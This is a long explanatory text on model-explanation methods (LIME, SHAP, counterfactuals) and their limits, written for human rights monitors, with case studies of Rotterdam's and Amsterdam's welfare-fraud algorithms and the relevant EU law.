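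Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* and tested it on a deliberately flawed classifier of huskies and wolves. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 new photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

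The researchers showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct. In the other two, the classifier mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations and answered again. Three independent readers judged which answers mentioned snow or the background.

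| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible clue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The classifier was bad, so the fall in trust was the right response. But the conditions were close to ideal for an explanation. Snow fills a patch of the picture that anyone can recognise, and everyone knows it isn't part of a wolf. The researchers picked students with technical training because the task required some knowledge of spurious correlations. Two of the ten predictions also gave strong hints, and 12 students had named snow before they saw any explanation.

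The experiment had no comparison group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change. It also tested only a bad classifier, so explanations might lower trust in a good one too. Participants said whether they trusted the model, but the study didn't measure whether they relied on it.

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME with people who had no technical training. Their classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 per cent accuracy, but LIME showed that it used words from message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training posts, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group. On ordinary web pages about the same subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57 per cent, while a version trained without many of these words reached 69 per cent. Workers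 from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, compared explanations of both versions and were good at picking the one that did better on the web pages. In another experiment, workers improved the original classifier by striking out irrelevant words in three rounds of less than four minutes each.

This is closer to a monitor's situation, and it is encouraging because a caseworker who has never studied machine learning can see that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion. A shortcut is harder to recognize when it looks like a legitimate clue. Suppose a model flags reports of attacks partly because they name a certain town. The town may be dangerous, or the office that supplied the training data may have worked mostly there. A caseworker can't tell which from seeing the town's name in an explanation.

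### LIME, step by step

Take a model that scores short reports for whether they describe an attack. To explain one score, LIME's software does the following:

1. It divides the input into parts that a person can recognise. In a text these are words. In an image they are superpixels, patches of neighbouring pixels that look alike.
2. It makes many altered copies, often thousands, each with a random selection of parts missing. A missing word disappears from the text and a missing patch turns grey.
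3. It runs the model on every copy and records the scores.
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more closely the copy resembles the original.
5. It fits a small linear model that predicts the recorded scores from the parts that are present.

The weights of the small linear model are the explanation. Formally, LIME looks for

$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\;\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

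where $x$ is the original input, $f$ is the black box and $g$ is a candidate explanation from a family $G$ of simple models. The term $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues set it to infinity for any explanation with more than $K$ words, which simply rules those out. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly the explanation imitates the black box near $x$:

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

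Each $z$ is an altered copy of the input, and $z'$ is a list that marks each part as present (1) or missing (0). $D$ is the distance between the copy and the original, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as that distance grows. A complicated model may behave almost like a simple one near a single input, as a short stretch of a curve looks straight.

To test whether LIME's explanations were faithful to the model, Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to models that used at most ten words for any one prediction, so they knew which words mattered. LIME recovered more than 90 per cent of them. These models were logistic regressions and decision trees, though, and a deep network is much harder to imitate. LIME could also be slow. In 2016, it took about ten minutes to explain one prediction of a large image network. At that rate, explaining the 12,700 alerts in the earlier Darfur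 example would have taken 88 days.

LIME cannot explain some model behaviour because of how it divides the input. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that calls sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tint covers the whole image, so the presence or absence of any one patch cannot account for the prediction. For the same reason, LIME would miss the camera-tint shortcut that could affect a search for burned villages.

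### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a team's winnings among its members. For a model, the members are the features. Imagine adding the words of a report one at a time and noting how much each word changes the score. The change may depend on which words are already there, so the calculation repeats this for every possible order and takes the average:

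$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

$F$ is the set of all $M$ features, $S$ is any group of features without $i$, and $v(S)$ is the score when only the features in $S$ are present. The fraction is the proportion of orderings of the features in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) on this formula. They require that the shares add up to the difference between this score and the baseline, that a missing feature get no share, and that a feature's share not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. They prove that, among methods that explain a score as a sum of shares, only Shapley values meet all three conditions. LIME with its usual settings fails at least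 one of them.

The proof does not specify what it means for a feature to be missing. Most models cannot accept a record with blanks, so SHAP uses the model's average score when only the features in $S$ are known. In practice the software often fills the gaps with values from other records, as if the features were independent. It may then run the model on records of people who could not exist, such as a six-year-old widow, and those scores affect the shares.

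The number of groups doubles with each added feature, so 20 words make more than a million. Lundberg and Lee therefore offer a shortcut, Kernel SHAP, which follows LIME's procedure but weights the copies differently. LIME gives the most weight to copies with little missing, but Kernel SHAP also gives a high weight to copies with almost everything missing. For a text of ten words, Kernel SHAP gives a copy with one word left 70 times the weight of a copy with five.

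### Two models with the same explanation

The following two invented models score reports of attacks. To keep the arithmetic short, only the words "detained" and "journalist" affect the score, and treating a word as missing means deleting it from the report.

| Words in the report | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| "detained" only | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| "journalist" only | 0.20 | 0.40 |
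| Both | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Two words can arrive in two orders. In Model A, "detained" adds 0.30 if it comes first and 0.70 if "journalist" is already there, so

$$\phi_{\text{detained}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.40 - 0.10) + (0.90 - 0.20)\big] = 0.50$$

$$\phi_{\text{journalist}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.20 - 0.10) + (0.90 - 0.40)\big] = 0.30$$

The shares add up to 0.80, the difference between 0.90 and 0.10, as they should. In Model B, "detained" adds 0.50 and "journalist" adds 0.30, in either order. A SHAP plot of a report with both words would therefore look the same for both models.

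But suppose the organisation reads every report that scores above 0.50, and a new report says that police detained a "reporter", a word neither model has learned. Model A scores the report 0.40, so it goes unread, while Model B scores it 0.60, so an analyst opens it. The organisation could not have foreseen this difference from the two plots, because they are identical.

The plots don't show how Model A combines the words. On its own, "detained" adds 0.30 and "journalist" adds 0.10. The remaining 0.40 appears only when both words are present, and Shapley values, by convention, split it equally between them.

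LIME does a little better here. If a copy's weight halves with each missing word, LIME gives "detained" 0.57 and "journalist" 0.37 in Model A, but 0.50 and 0.30 in Model B. Its small linear model matches Model B exactly. For Model A, it predicts 0.86 for the full report instead of 0.90, a sign that the words interact. An analyst who sees only the bars would miss this error, which Ribeiro and colleagues suggested estimating and showing to the user.

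Instead of relying on the shares, an analyst with access to the model could delete "journalist" and run the model again to see how the prediction changes. In a 40-word report, deleting each word in turn takes 40 queries, and deleting every pair takes 780 more. Most monitors could run that many queries for an alert they intend to publish.

### Why explanations of one alert can differ

LIME picks its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same report can produce different explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this noise, but its robustness depends on the number of copies and on how close the words' weights are. Suppose two words have true weights of 0.05 and 0.04, each is present in half the copies, and the scores scatter by about 0.2 around the linear model. With 500 equally weighted copies, LIME would rank the two words in the wrong order in roughly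 one run in three. With 15,000 copies, that falls to about one in 65. An organisation can detect the problem by repeating the run, and using more copies to reduce it usually takes little extra computation.

Generating more copies does not help in choosing $\sigma$. In Model A, LIME gives "detained" a weight of 0.50 if all copies count equally, and close to 0.70 if only the nearest copies count. Each figure accurately summarizes the model's behavior over a different range of changes.

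Disagreement between methods is a larger problem. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found conflicting results. One described two explanations of a refused loan that disagreed on whether a past bankruptcy counted for or against refusal.

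The researchers then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods on several kinds of data. They used enough samples for the results to settle, so random noise cannot explain much of what they found. One model used seven facts about a defendant to predict the risk category that COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, had assigned. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rankings of those facts were negatively correlated for multiple defendants. For a network that sorted news sentences by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same word the same place among the top 11 less than 10 per cent of the time.

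That last figure may overstate the disagreement. If one list is a copy of another with a new word at the top, every other word moves down a place, so the lists share 10 of their 11 words but score zero for matching places. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed well, with 95 per cent of their top patches in common. Two of the gradient methods, compared pixel by pixel, had almost no correlation.

Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong, as LIME and SHAP do for Model A, because they measure slightly different things. But people then choose between the explanations for poor reasons. Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to 25 researchers and practitioners. About a third of their choices were based on a method's general reputation, such as its theory or how recent it was, and another third on which explanation better matched intuition. Of the 14 people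 who had encountered such conflicts in their own work, only two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful.

Intuition is a bad guide for finding a model's shortcuts. Someone who preferred the explanation that made sense would have chosen a picture with the wolf's ears marked over one with the snow marked, and missed the shortcut. Picking explanations this way can also damage a monitor's credibility. If an organisation runs six methods and publishes only the result it finds most persuasive, an opponent can run the other five and publish any that disagree. Choosing the method before looking at any output would remove the temptation to select a result this way.

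### What the impossibility theorems prove

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask whether a user can learn from an attribution how a model would respond to a changed input. Their main theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares it assigns to features add up to the difference between the model's score and a baseline. It is linear if, in a model whose features do not interact, each feature gets the share it would get on its own. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients, which came up in the discussion of saliency maps. LIME is not complete, so the theorem does not cover it.

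Suppose a model forecasts displacement from rainfall alone. It gives one district a score of 0.70, and its average score across all districts is 0.40. Completeness requires the inputs' shares to add up to the difference, so rainfall's share must be 0.30. But that share depends on an average over places with very different weather, so the score could rise, fall or stay the same if the district had slightly more rain. An analyst who took the positive share to mean that more rain leads to more displacement would be guessing.

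Bilodeau and colleagues prove this for models with any number of inputs. For any behaviour near the case in question and any value of the share, they can construct a model that has both. A user therefore cannot work back from the share to the behaviour. They express the result in terms of a test for some behaviour, such as the score rising with an input. Its sensitivity is the chance of detecting the behaviour when it is there, and its specificity is the chance of ruling it out when it isn't. For any test that uses only the attribution,

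$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss achieves 0.5 on both, and the theorem rules out any guarantee of doing better.

The guarantee has to hold for every model in a rich class, including contrived ones, so attributions might work better on real models. The researchers checked this by training ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. They used attributions to predict whether a small increase in an input would raise the score, and whether the score was sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, every method was near chance, but the experiment treated each pixel as a feature, whereas LIME normally uses patches of pixels.

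SHAP compares a case with the average case, whereas the experiments concerned small changes around a single case, so its supporters could fairly object that it was never meant to answer these questions. But people do use it to answer them. Bilodeau and colleagues cite, for example, a study of cancer trials whose researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the survival results.

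The theorem also assumes inputs that can take many values, such as rainfall or age. A word is either present or absent, so it does not meet that condition, although Models A and B show that similar problems can arise with words.

Bilodeau and colleagues instead recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model many times. For models whose output never changes faster than their input, they calculate how many queries it takes to find out whether a 5 per cent change can move the score by more than 1 per cent. If the user accepts missing up to one sensitive model in ten, their formula gives five queries for a single input and about 20,000 for ten inputs changed together. The number grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the method works for a few suspicious features but not for all the pixels in a satellite image.

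### Data scientists who misread the plots

The students in the husky study knew they were looking for a reason to trust or distrust a classifier. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, observed 11 data scientists in conditions closer to ordinary work. Each received a model that predicted income from US census data, a tutorial, and either SHAP or a generalised additive model. A generalised additive model adds up a separate curve for each input, so its curves serve as the explanation.

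The researchers had planted flaws in the data. For one in ten high earners, for example, they had replaced the person's age with 38, the average, which made the predictions jump at that age. Four of the 11 noticed this. Three noticed that the data recorded education twice. Only one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were the same category. But ten saw a broader problem with using a model trained on 1994 data today.

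Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Few could accurately describe what the plots showed, and many trusted the tools too much, partly because the tools were publicly available. They leaned towards putting the model into use even when the researchers showed them manipulated explanations that made no sense, though more experienced people did so less. The first study shows that most professionals can miss a flaw that is visible in a plot. It does not show that the plots made anyone worse at finding flaws, because all 11 participants used a tool.

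Even people who understand a plot may struggle to use it on the next case. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) tested this with LIME and SHAP. More than three-quarters of the 46 participants felt that the explanations did not give them enough information to judge a new example. Among those who used SHAP, people with more machine learning experience scored higher. Most human rights monitors have less of this experience than the participants in either study.

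These findings fit what Bhatt and colleagues found in organisations, where engineers were the main readers of explanations and used them to debug models before release. Explanations rarely reached the people the models affected. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) recommends that users first state the question they want to answer, such as whether a model relies on a spurious correlation, and then test whether they can answer it with the method.

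### Checking whether an attribution suits the model

Some researchers who still see a use for attributions have looked for ways to tell when attributions are safe to rely on. *InstaSHAP* (2025) proposes training a generalised additive model on the same data as the black box. If the additive model easily matches the black box's accuracy or reproduces its predictions, SHAP explanations are generally trustworthy for those data. If it can't, users should be wary of them. An additive model could copy Model B exactly but not Model A, so the test would distinguish them. Reproducing the predictions is the safer check, because two models can be equally accurate for different reasons.

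The same paper describes the gap between additive models and black boxes as extremely large for practical image and language tasks. SHAP would therefore often fail the test on satellite tiles and documents, where monitors most want explanations. It is more likely to pass on a table with a few dozen columns. But an organisation whose additive model performs as well as its black box could use the additive model and would not need SHAP. The test is more useful to someone investigating a model that belongs to somebody else.

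Another response is to score groups of features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that ordinary attributions have even worse problems than Bilodeau and colleagues suggest, since they fail on very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It also proves a positive result for group attributions. In the example above, a separate entry for the pair "detained" and "journalist" would show 0.40 for Model A and zero for Model B. Deciding which groups to include is difficult because a 40-word report contains over a trillion of them.

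*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests training models so that different explanation methods agree about them, which spares users from choosing between explanations. The explanations may still be wrong, since two methods can make the same mistake. The paper takes no position on how much explanations are worth and treats them as one signal among other checks.

Agreement between models may be more informative. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024, since revised), Wang, Ragodos and colleagues generated data with known relationships and compared these with the explanations from SHAP and LIME. Accurate models often led to misleading explanations, mainly when the features were correlated. The explanations were more reliable when several equally accurate models gave similar ones. A monitor could run this check by training its classifier ten times and comparing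 the shares. This would catch the case from the first section in which one model relies on blackened ground and another on missing roofs, but it would not catch the reliance on snow, because snow predicts the label in the 20 photographs used to train every model.

Wang and colleagues examined a different misreading, in which people mistake an explanation of a model for a fact about the world. They reviewed 181 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME and found this mistake in about 42.5 per cent of them. It is just as tempting in human rights work. A SHAP plot may suggest that a displacement forecast relied on food prices, but it cannot establish that food prices drove people from their homes.

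They advise using explanations to propose hypotheses and testing those hypotheses by other means. One such hypothesis was that the classifier relied on snow. Ribeiro and colleagues knew it was right because they had chosen the photographs. Anyone else could have tested it by pasting the same husky onto grass and running the classifier again.

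## Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model: when monitors examine a black box that a state uses

The test of changing one thing in a photograph and running the classifier again also works on records about people. Reporters applied it to a model that Rotterdam, the second-largest city in the Netherlands, used to choose welfare recipients for fraud investigations. From 2017 to 2021 the model scored each of the city's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients between 0 and 1, and every year the city investigated about 1,000 of those with the highest scores. Investigators made some of them hand over bank statements and visited others at home, where they went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes.

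Rotterdam stopped using the model in 2021, after auditors found that residents could not tell whether it had flagged them and that some of its inputs could bias its results. In 2023 the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED published an account of how the model had worked.

### Two years of requests and one mistake

The reporters sent freedom of information requests to governments across Europe. Rotterdam first sent the source code, a list of the inputs with their relative importance, its own evaluations and a handbook for its data scientists. It sent the model file later, when it faced possible court action. According to Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, in *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, Rotterdam was the only one of dozens of cities to grant this level of access.

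Rotterdam refused to release the training data, citing privacy. Instead, it sent a web page with charts of each input, and the code behind the charts turned out to contain the real records, without names or postcodes. The city said this should not have happened and asked the reporters to delete the data. They kept the records for their analysis, which they said was in the public interest. Feathers (2023), in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, notes that most municipalities are less forthcoming than Rotterdam.

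The model was a gradient boosting machine, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Training builds the trees one after another, and each new tree tries to correct the errors that remain:

$$F_m(x) = F_{m-1}(x) + \eta\,h_m(x)$$

Here $h_m$ is the $m$-th tree, $\eta$ sets how much each tree counts, and the software converts the final total into a score. Rotterdam's model had 500 trees with up to nine yes-or-no questions each. Anyone could read one tree in a minute, but the 500 together could hold 4,500 questions about 315 inputs, and each answer affects which questions follow.

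The inputs included age, gender, languages and the length of the person's last relationship. *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), the WIRED article republished by the Pulitzer Center, reports that 54 of the inputs were caseworkers' subjective assessments. One field recorded only whether a caseworker had written a comment, so praise and criticism had the same effect on the score.

The training data covered 12,707 people whom the city had already investigated. About half had broken a rule, compared with 21 per cent in a random sample of recipients. Only 52 were under 27, though a representative set would have had about 880. Yet being young raised the score more than anything else.

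Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model 50 per cent better than random selection. If that figure refers to the share of correct alerts, about 315 of every 1,000 people it flagged had broken a rule, compared with 210 of 1,000 picked at random. The other 685 faced an investigation despite having broken no rule. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the evaluation for the reporters, called the model "essentially random guessing". That is harsh but close to accurate, since on the same assumption the top tenth of scores would contain 15 per cent of the people who had broken a rule and 9 per cent of those who hadn't. The training data also did not separate deliberate fraud from honest mistakes on forms, which accounted for many of the violations.

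### Changing one attribute at a time

The reporters used two tests. In the group comparison, they scored the real records, drew a line at the top 10 per cent and compared, for example, the share of women above the line with the share of men. In the controlled test, they made two copies of the data, set everyone's gender to male in one and female in the other, and left everything else alone. The average effect of gender on the score is then

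$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[f(x_i^{\text{female}}) - f(x_i^{\text{male}})\big]$$

where $f$ is the model and $x_i$ is the record of person $i$. Some inputs have to change together, because a parent with no children makes no sense. Braun and colleagues found more than 130 such dependencies in the code and the data. Some altered records may still have described very unusual people, such as someone over 60 with a young child. The reporters also repeated the tests on synthetic records, to make sure that relying on the model's own training data had not biased the results, and the findings were mostly similar.

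People who had not passed the Dutch language requirement were almost twice as likely to be flagged as those who had. Changing only that input from passed to not passed still made a flag more than 1.5 times as likely. About 20 inputs concerned language, and changing all the measures of Dutch skills from strong to poor made a flag 2.22 times as likely.

Parents were slightly more than twice as likely to be above the line as people without children, but changing everyone's record to show one child raised the share above the line only from 10 to about 10.9 per cent. Most of the gap therefore came from inputs that go along with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship. Changing gender alone, by contrast, made a difference of almost 0.02 to the score, but women's average score was only 0.01 higher than men's because other inputs partly offset the effect.

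Small differences between people could together put someone at risk of investigation. The WIRED article starts with a typical 30-year-old man, ranked 16,815th from the bottom of a list of 30,000, where anyone above 27,000 risked investigation. Changing his gender to female moved the profile up 4,542 places. Adding two children, a recent separation and trouble paying bills moved it up another 7,360, past the 27,000 threshold. The reporters estimated the ranking from the mean and spread of the city's scores, so the exact places are unreliable. The size of each step also depends on the order of the changes, as it did for "detained" and "journalist" in the previous section.

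### A counterfactual explanation and what it leaves out

A counterfactual explanation is a statement of what would have had to be different for the model to give another result. The software looks for the smallest change that does this. If $f(x)$ is above the threshold $t$, it searches for

$$x' = \underset{z}{\arg\min}\; d(x, z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(z) < t$$

where $d$ measures how far an altered record is from the real one.

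A hypothetical 34-year-old woman has one child and two flatmates, moved a year ago and has not passed the Dutch exam. The model gives her a score of 0.63, and the city investigates everyone who scores above 0.60.

| Single change to her record | New score | Still flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| She has passed the Dutch exam | 0.57 | No |
| She has lived at her address for ten years | 0.58 | No |
| She is a man | 0.59 | No |
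| She has no child | 0.61 | Yes |

Each of the top three rows gives a true counterfactual explanation. Which one the software returns depends on $d$, and there is no natural way to decide whether passing an exam is a smaller change than nine more years at an address. The city could truthfully write that she would have avoided investigation by passing the exam, without mentioning gender. The letter's advice might also become outdated, since Rotterdam retrained its model every year.

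If the letter did mention gender, it would show that gender made the difference in her case, which a lawyer might well use, but not that women in general were worse off. Men and women can follow different branches of the trees, so being male may raise one person's score and lower another's. The Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023) describes how Pepita Ceelie, a 61-year-old resident whom the city had investigated twice, entered her details into the reporters' reconstruction of the model. Changing the gender from male to female raised the score from a little above 0.4 to 0.5123. That increase is roughly five times the average effect across the training data, so generalising from Ceelie's case would badly overstate the effect.

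A model may discriminate even if no counterfactual explanation names a protected trait. Rotterdam's model had no input for ethnicity, so no search could return "had you not come from a migrant family". But it did have language inputs, and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers selecting people by language to be indirect discrimination by origin. Monitors can only see such a pattern by comparing many people.

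Group comparisons also leave open whether the scores are accurate, because an accurate model would give young people higher scores if they broke the rules more often. To check, the reporters needed to know which people in the data had broken a rule, but Rotterdam refused to tell them. Even that information might have misled them, because it depended partly on whom investigators had chosen to look at. Tamilla Abdul-Aliyeva of Amnesty International argues that using an attribute such as age to select people is discrimination even when it doesn't raise their scores. On her view, the list of inputs is enough to show discrimination, whether or not the scores are accurate.

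### What a monitor can do with each kind of access

Braun and colleagues got their main findings by feeding records into the model and comparing the scores, so it is a little misleading that they present their work as taking the model apart from the inside instead of analysing its outputs. Someone who could only submit queries could have run the controlled test on gender, but would have needed realistic records, which the accidental disclosure supplied. The source code was useful because it contained a test for bias that the city confirmed it had never run, although it said it had run similar ones.

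| What the monitor has | What it can find out | What it still cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| The list of inputs | Whether the model receives sensitive facts | How much each one matters |
| An explanation from the authority | One account of one decision | Whether other accounts fit equally well |
| Queries | What happens when any input changes | How the authority chose its training data |
| Model, code and training records | Differences between groups, gaps in the data | Error rates in each group |
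| All of these and the outcomes | Error rates in each group | Whether officials judged the cases fairly |

The list of inputs alone is worth requesting early. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes) argues that the city could have identified the model's biases before using it, by examining its categories and their history in Dutch welfare policy.

A monitor also needs to know how officials used the scores. Oran, a Rotterdam resident who cleared his name of welfare fraud after two appeals, asked the city for his risk scores and waited five months for them. They were in the top 15 per cent, but his file showed that the city had picked him in a check on single men, without using the model. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of his scores would not have shown why the city investigated him.

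### When the authority writes the explanation

A person who receives only the authority's explanation is in a weak position. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that this position is close to hopeless. An engineer debugging a model wants an explanation that reveals its faults, but an authority defending a decision would rather have one that nobody can contest. The authority can choose among many explanations, because a complicated model has no single true reason for its output.

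Results on small public datasets show how much room there is for choice among counterfactual explanations. In German credit data with 20 inputs, every individual had more than 100. The choice of model also affects which counterfactuals work. For a typical individual, fewer than half of those that worked for a boosted tree model also worked for a logistic regression.

With SHAP, the authority can also choose which people to compare the individual with. Without falsifying anything, Rotterdam could make gender's share exactly zero by comparing a woman only with other women, because gender would then be the same in every record.

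Bordt and colleagues argue that an outside examiner could catch this only by querying the model, and that an examiner who can do that should ignore the explanation and test the decisions directly. They conclude that in such disputes explanations of single decisions are "either trivial or harmful".

Much of this applies to Rotterdam. In 2021 a city councillor still insisted that there was "no bias in both the input and output" of the algorithm, but reporters found bias by running their own tests. Ceelie's session with the reconstruction also supports the argument indirectly. She tested counterfactuals, and the session was informative because she chose the changes herself.

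But their conclusion goes too far. They show that an authority could pick a flattering explanation, and they have no data on how often authorities do. The importance list that Rotterdam supplied ranked age far above every other input, and the reporters also found in their tests that age mattered a great deal. The list could have given the reporters a lead even without the model, though they could not have confirmed it. An examiner who can query a model still has to choose what to test, and 315 inputs make 49,455 pairs, so a list that suggests where to start is useful.

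An explanation also commits the authority to a claim. If the city tells a woman that passing the exam would have kept her off the list, but the list includes someone who passed and whose record is otherwise identical to hers, the city has a contradiction to explain. Recipients could compare their letters to look for such contradictions. A regulator could set the explanation method and the comparison group in advance, although the authority would still choose the model. Even with these checks, an authority's explanation is not good evidence that a decision was fair.

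### What European law asks for

Claimants can sometimes win without explaining the model. SyRI was a Dutch government system that public bodies could use when they suspected fraud in a neighbourhood. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020*, it selected residents for further investigation, and only two of the five projects that municipalities requested in its first five years went ahead. In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled against the system, relying mostly on the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights and on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, reports that the claimants suspected that SyRI used machine learning but could not prove it, because the government did not allow a thorough enough examination of the software. They won partly because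 of that lack of transparency.

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, dealt with explanations more directly in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as insufficient. The GDPR entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". According to the judgment, Dun & Bradstreet had told her that certain social and demographic data received "equal weighting", and claimed that anything more was a trade secret.

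The Court held in February 2025 that she could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data (quoted in datenschutz notizen, a German data protection blog). The word "actually" in effect requires a faithful explanation, so a plausible account of credit scoring in general would not be enough. But Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* stresses that the right does not extend to the algorithm itself. A company that claims a trade secret must take the matter to an authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests.

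The judgment also suggests that telling people how far different data would have changed the result can be enough. That is close to a counterfactual explanation and has the same gap, since every row in the invented table was faithful to the model. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had asked for more, including a list of scores calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after the woman's own score. She could have used that list to compare herself with other people, much as the reporters compared people in Rotterdam.

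Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to a clear explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. It applies when an official or a company bases the decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. This right could reach further than the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions, which Rotterdam could have tried to avoid by pointing out that a human consultant always assessed the people its model flagged. It also covers the system's role, which Oran needed explained, but it is less clear whether opening an investigation would count as a decision with serious enough effects.

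The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date Article 86 would start to apply. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has since moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as welfare and 2 August 2028 for others. A lawyer could argue that Article 86 already applies, because it is in a different chapter from those duties. But the right it grants depends on a system counting as high-risk, so December 2027 is the safer date for a monitor to plan around.

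Legal experts do not think current explanation methods clearly satisfy even the older law, the GDPR. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed experts in law and AI several kinds of explanation of an automated credit decision, including SHAP and counterfactuals. They collected nine valid questionnaires and six interviews. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information, and the researchers could not say that any one method complied with the GDPR. The experts judged an explanation largely by whether it would help a person exercise their rights. Nine people chosen for their expertise can't represent the whole profession, but lawyers would have to use these explanations in a dispute, so their difficulty with them is a bad sign.

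### Amsterdam's readable model

Amsterdam tried to avoid the black box altogether. Its model, Smart Check, scored new welfare applications to decide which ones investigators should examine. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes it as an explainable boosting machine with 15 inputs, none of them gender or nationality. This is a kind of generalised additive model. In its simplest form, with $f_i$ as the curve for input $x_i$, the formula is

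$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(b + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_{15}(x_{15})\big)$$

In such a model, the same change to one input shifts the sum inside the brackets by the same amount for everyone. This removes the difficulty with Ceelie's case, because the effect of a change in one person's record is the same for other people.

Amsterdam also disclosed its model promptly and invited criticism. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that a council of benefit recipients and their advocates persuaded the city to drop inputs such as age. Openness gave the council specifics to object to, but it didn't win their trust. In March 2022 the council called for an end to the project, arguing that it affected fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. A better explanation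 of the model would not have answered those objections. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* reports a similar reaction in a study of benefit recipients, whose trust in AI welfare decisions rose only slightly when researchers offered a hypothetical right of appeal.

The readable curves also did not show whether the model was fair. The city learned this by having investigators check the applications the model flagged. It also ran the reporters' tests on its own records and returned the totals. The reporters could then calculate the kinds of error rates that Rotterdam had withheld, though they had to trust the city's figures. Among applicants with nothing worth investigating, the first version wrongly flagged 44 per cent of those without Dutch nationality and 26 per cent of those with it. Among the applicants it flagged, however, it was wrong more often about Dutch nationals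 (40 per cent) than about others (33 per cent).

Both figures are correct, but they conflict because about 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants in the data were labelled as worth investigating, compared with only 47 per cent of the Dutch. When those shares differ, an imperfect model generally can't equalise both kinds of error. The city chose to equalise the share of each group that was wrongly flagged, and reweighted the training cases until the shares for Western and non-Western applicants were almost equal.

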